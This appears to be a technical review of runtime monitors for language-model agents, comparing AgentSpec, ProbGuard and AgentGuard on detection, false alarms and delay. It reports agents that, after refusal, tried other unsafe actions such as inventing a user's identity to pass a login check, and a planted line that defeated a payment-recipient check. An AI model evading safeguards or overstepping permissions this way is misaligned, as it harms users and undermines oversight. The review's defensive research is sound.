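Suppose a user tells a household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The agent finds the mug, fills it, picks it up and finds the laptop. The next step goes as follows.

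1. The language model proposes the action "pour", and AgentSpec intercepts it.
2. The action matches the trigger of a rule about pouring.
3. A short Python function looks up the target in a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The laptop is not on the list, so the condition for intervening is true.
4. The rule's response is "stop", which ends the task before the robot pours.

A rule can also require the user's permission, run a fixed action or have the language model reconsider. A bank-transfer rule, for example, could require the user to confirm a transfer unless the recipient is a verified family member.

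AgentSpec uses a minimal abstraction from text to states. Each Python function takes an action and its history and returns yes or no. AgentSpec does not predict later events.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of agent. A coding agent received 750 risky requests and tried to run a program 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79 per cent. The paper reports more than 90 per cent, which matches its counts excluding two categories where the agent's programs lacked the requested flaw. The researchers then acted as the user and judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless.

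Without the rules, the household robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous instructions in a category. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. Its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent, so it finished about one in thirteen fewer. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios.

These results show that rules work well against risks their authors know about. To limit overfitting, Wang and colleagues developed rules on a tenth of the risky cases and tested them on the rest. But cases from one collection can be very similar, and the pouring rule alone prevented 96 of the robot's 250 risky scenarios.

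### A Markov chain learned from past runs

A rule that forbids an unsafe state may take effect too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to fetch a parcel are each safe, but together they may lead to a fire. ProbGuard therefore estimates the probability that a run will stay safe.

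The software builds its model before deployment. It reduces each moment of a recorded run to answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination of answers is a state of a Markov chain. The software then counts how often one state follows another. In the stove example, the robot went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on, in the kitchen" 31 times out of 184, which gives a probability of 16.8 per cent.

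Counting alone would give a probability of zero to any transition that never occurred in the recordings. To avoid this, the software adds one to the count of every transition that an expert considers possible. If three transitions are possible from the first state, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/187, or 0.5 per cent.

The model checker PRISM calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one. ProbGuard intervenes if this probability is below a threshold. It can stop the task or add a warning to the agent's prompt, giving the rule, the current state and the risky transition. The agent may go ahead despite the warning.

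Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. They built the Markov chains from 30 recorded runs of each task.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completions lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Stop, 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.9 |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.9 |
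| Stop, 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.1 |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.3 |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.4 |

*The first two columns of figures come from Wang and Wei. The last is calculated from them.*

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the agent finished only about one task in ten. Warnings reduced task completion far less for each unsafe run they prevented, because the agent could correct its plan and continue. They still left one run in seven unsafe, which would be too many if the danger were a kitchen fire.

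The researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, they report warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. One check took about 100 milliseconds, so the shortest warning would have arrived too late.

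### An MDP updated while the agent runs

AgentGuard builds its model while the agent runs. Koohestani describes how it could monitor RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. The developer lists the actions, the properties to check, and the states, such as "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug".

1. Each time RepairAgent uses a tool, a line of added code logs the old state, the action and the new state.
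2. A background thread takes the record from a queue and updates the transition probabilities of an MDP from the observed frequencies.
3. At intervals, the thread translates the MDP into PRISM's language and passes it to Storm, another probabilistic model checker.
4. Storm computes quantities such as the probability of a successful fix and the expected number of steps.
5. If a result crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or run a response that the developer has chosen.

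AgentGuard runs in parallel with the agent, which does not wait for the result of a check before acting. This makes AgentGuard better suited to detecting that an agent is repeating the same steps without making progress than to blocking a single dangerous command.

Koohestani proposes using the MDP's maximum probability of success to predict whether the agent will fix the bug, but that maximum assumes the agent always takes the best action. Suppose that after forming a hypothesis, RepairAgent searches the code 75 per cent of the time and looks for similar function calls 25 per cent of the time. If the first choice leads to a fix in 20 per cent of cases and the second in 60 per cent, the maximum is 0.6, but the agent's real chance is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. Similarly, the minimum expected number of steps would understate how many steps the agent takes if it often chooses inefficient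 actions. A Markov chain that includes how often the agent chooses each action, like ProbGuard's, would give better forecasts.

The paper shows that the parts can work together, but it does not measure accuracy, delay or any effect on completed tasks. Koohestani acknowledges that developers have to define the states by hand and that repeatedly checking the whole model could require a lot of computation. He suggests incremental verification, which Forejt and colleagues applied to MDPs.

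### The cost of a check beside the cost of the agent

A language-model agent leaves much more time for checking than a robot's control loop does. AgentSpec took an average of 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate its conditions for the coding agent, whose whole runs took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the household robot, whose runs took 9.82 seconds. Ten checks would therefore add about 0.1 per cent to a run of either agent.

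ProbGuard's probability calculation took 430 milliseconds per decision, more than eight control periods for a robot that issues 20 commands a second. These calculations would lengthen a 9.82-second household task with ten decisions by 44 per cent. Wang and Wei avoid most of the delay by computing the probability for every state in advance. Each decision then took 28 milliseconds with 16 states, which would lengthen the same task by about 3 per cent, and less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states.

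Ten yes-or-no questions give up to 1,024 states. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of states, each decision would take about 1.8 seconds. A better implementation could probably avoid this growth, because looking up a stored number should not take longer in a larger model.

The response to a failed check can take much longer than the check itself. A person who needs 30 seconds to approve a program more than doubles the length of a 25-second run, and asking the language model to reconsider means running it again. Intervening early can also reduce the model's computation. Wang and Wei report that ProbGuard used 12.05 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text a language model processes) than AgentSpec. Some of that reduction may come from tasks ProbGuard stopped before they finished.

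Neither paper compares total task time with and without the monitor. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no benchmark that jointly measures how much a verifier can check, how much delay it adds and how many tasks the agent completes both safely and correctly.

The last of these measures can reveal a bigger drawback than delay. Dantas and colleagues describe a test of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, the agents tried other unsafe actions, such as inventing a user's identity to get past a login check. This finding comes from one study, and the reviewers rate the evidence as very uncertain.

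Offering the agent a permitted alternative seems to work better than refusing. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which steers the language model towards a permitted tool call as the model writes it. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent and task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

### Whether the abstraction captures what matters

Converting tool calls into events is much harder than checking the events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) studied this conversion in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying recorded runs through an existing monitor. One of their rules requires approval before any deletion. In one recording, the agent searched a database, read an entry, asked for confirmation and deleted the entry. The software reduced these four calls to two events, "approval" and "destructive action", and the run passed the check.

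On AgentDojo, a collection of recorded attacks on agents, five such rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because those tasks often involve paying people.

Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the recordings, not to the logic, and propose twelve fields that future recordings should include. Their own software also had errors, partly because it recognised approvals by fragments of words. One fragment, "ack", also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After they corrected this and a similar error, detection rose from 61.6 to the reported 70.1 per cent.

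A more specific rule can check where the agent got the recipient of a payment. This rule separated attacks from normal work better, but it relied on text that an attacker could write. A single planted line defeated a simple version of the check in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers stopped this attack by tying each recipient to the lookup that had returned it, which caused no extra false alarms. They tested the checks only on recorded runs, so the results do not show how an agent would react to being blocked.

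The events also have to identify the object of each action. If an agent validates one data file and then uses another, a monitor that records only "validated" and "used" will miss the error. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks each file through a run and applies the rule "validate before use" to it. The record also has to separate attempts from results. If a monitor blocks a deletion but logs it as completed, later checks will run as if the file were gone. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) builds this distinction into a common interface for different monitors.

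Some checks depend on questions that have no certain answer, such as whether a message contains personal data, so the programs that detect such data will sometimes be wrong. Suppose two detectors each miss 5 per cent of leaks, and a leak gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, 0.25 per cent of leaks get through, but if both fail on the same unusual phrasing, the figure can be as high as 5 per cent. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute upper limits on the probability of a violation that hold however the errors are related. The monitor still needs each detector's correct error rate, which may change when people phrase things differently.

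### Who writes the rules

Writing AgentSpec's rules took expert work, although 25 rules covered all 750 requests to the coding agent. Wang and colleagues also asked o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write rules from examples. The generated rules stopped 87.26 per cent of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper reports 95.56 per cent as both the rules' precision and the share of risky cases they stopped. It reports recall, which normally means that same share, as 70.96 per cent, so it is unclear how many hazards the rules missed.

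Some of the rules were wrong. One protected only the system files mentioned in the examples, and another banned all pouring, including watering plants. A driving rule made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. Wang and colleagues suggest making the requirements more precise and including good driving practice in the prompt.

Newer models may write better rules, but a rule with valid syntax can still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Of the translations, 96.1 per cent had valid syntax, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. Ferrando accepts the use of language models to help draft specifications, provided someone validates the result.

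Wang and Wei say ProbGuard avoids hand-written rules because it constructs the formal property from a definition of the unsafe state. An expert still has to supply that definition, choose the yes-or-no questions that distinguish the model's states, and specify which transitions are possible. For the household robot, this took about 200 lines of Python. If the expert doesn't include a question about whether there is a pan on the stove, the model will treat an empty stove and one with a pan of hot oil on it as the same state.

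Wang and Wei acknowledge that leaving out something relevant can bias the probabilities, and that their statistical guarantees do not cover this error. In their strongest form, the guarantees also require between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs for the household tasks, far more than the 30 they used. They say they wanted to test whether the monitor was useful with a realistic amount of data, not to certify it.

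### After the agent changes

Like other action checks, a hand-written rule still applies after an operator installs a new language model, but it may not cover a new tool. A rule triggered by the action "transfer" will not fire if the agent gains a second payment tool with another name, or writes a program that contacts the bank directly.

ProbGuard has the opposite problem, because its probabilities describe the agent that produced the recordings. Suppose that agent switched off the stove before leaving the kitchen 95 per cent of the time, a new agent does so 80 per cent of the time, and leaving the stove on always leads to a violation. The monitor would still predict a 95 per cent chance of safety and would not intervene at a threshold of 0.9. Wang and Wei do not update the model during operation and list online updates as future work.

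AgentGuard updates its model, but old observations can outweigh new ones, as they did for the slip estimate on the icy grid. The developer could restart the count after each known update, but would then have little data at first.

Recording new runs for ProbGuard after an update may be practical. Thirty simulated runs of a household task take about five minutes at roughly 10 seconds each, so an operator could rebuild the Markov chain before releasing the new version. This approach is harder to apply to changes in an agent's memory, which can happen after every task.
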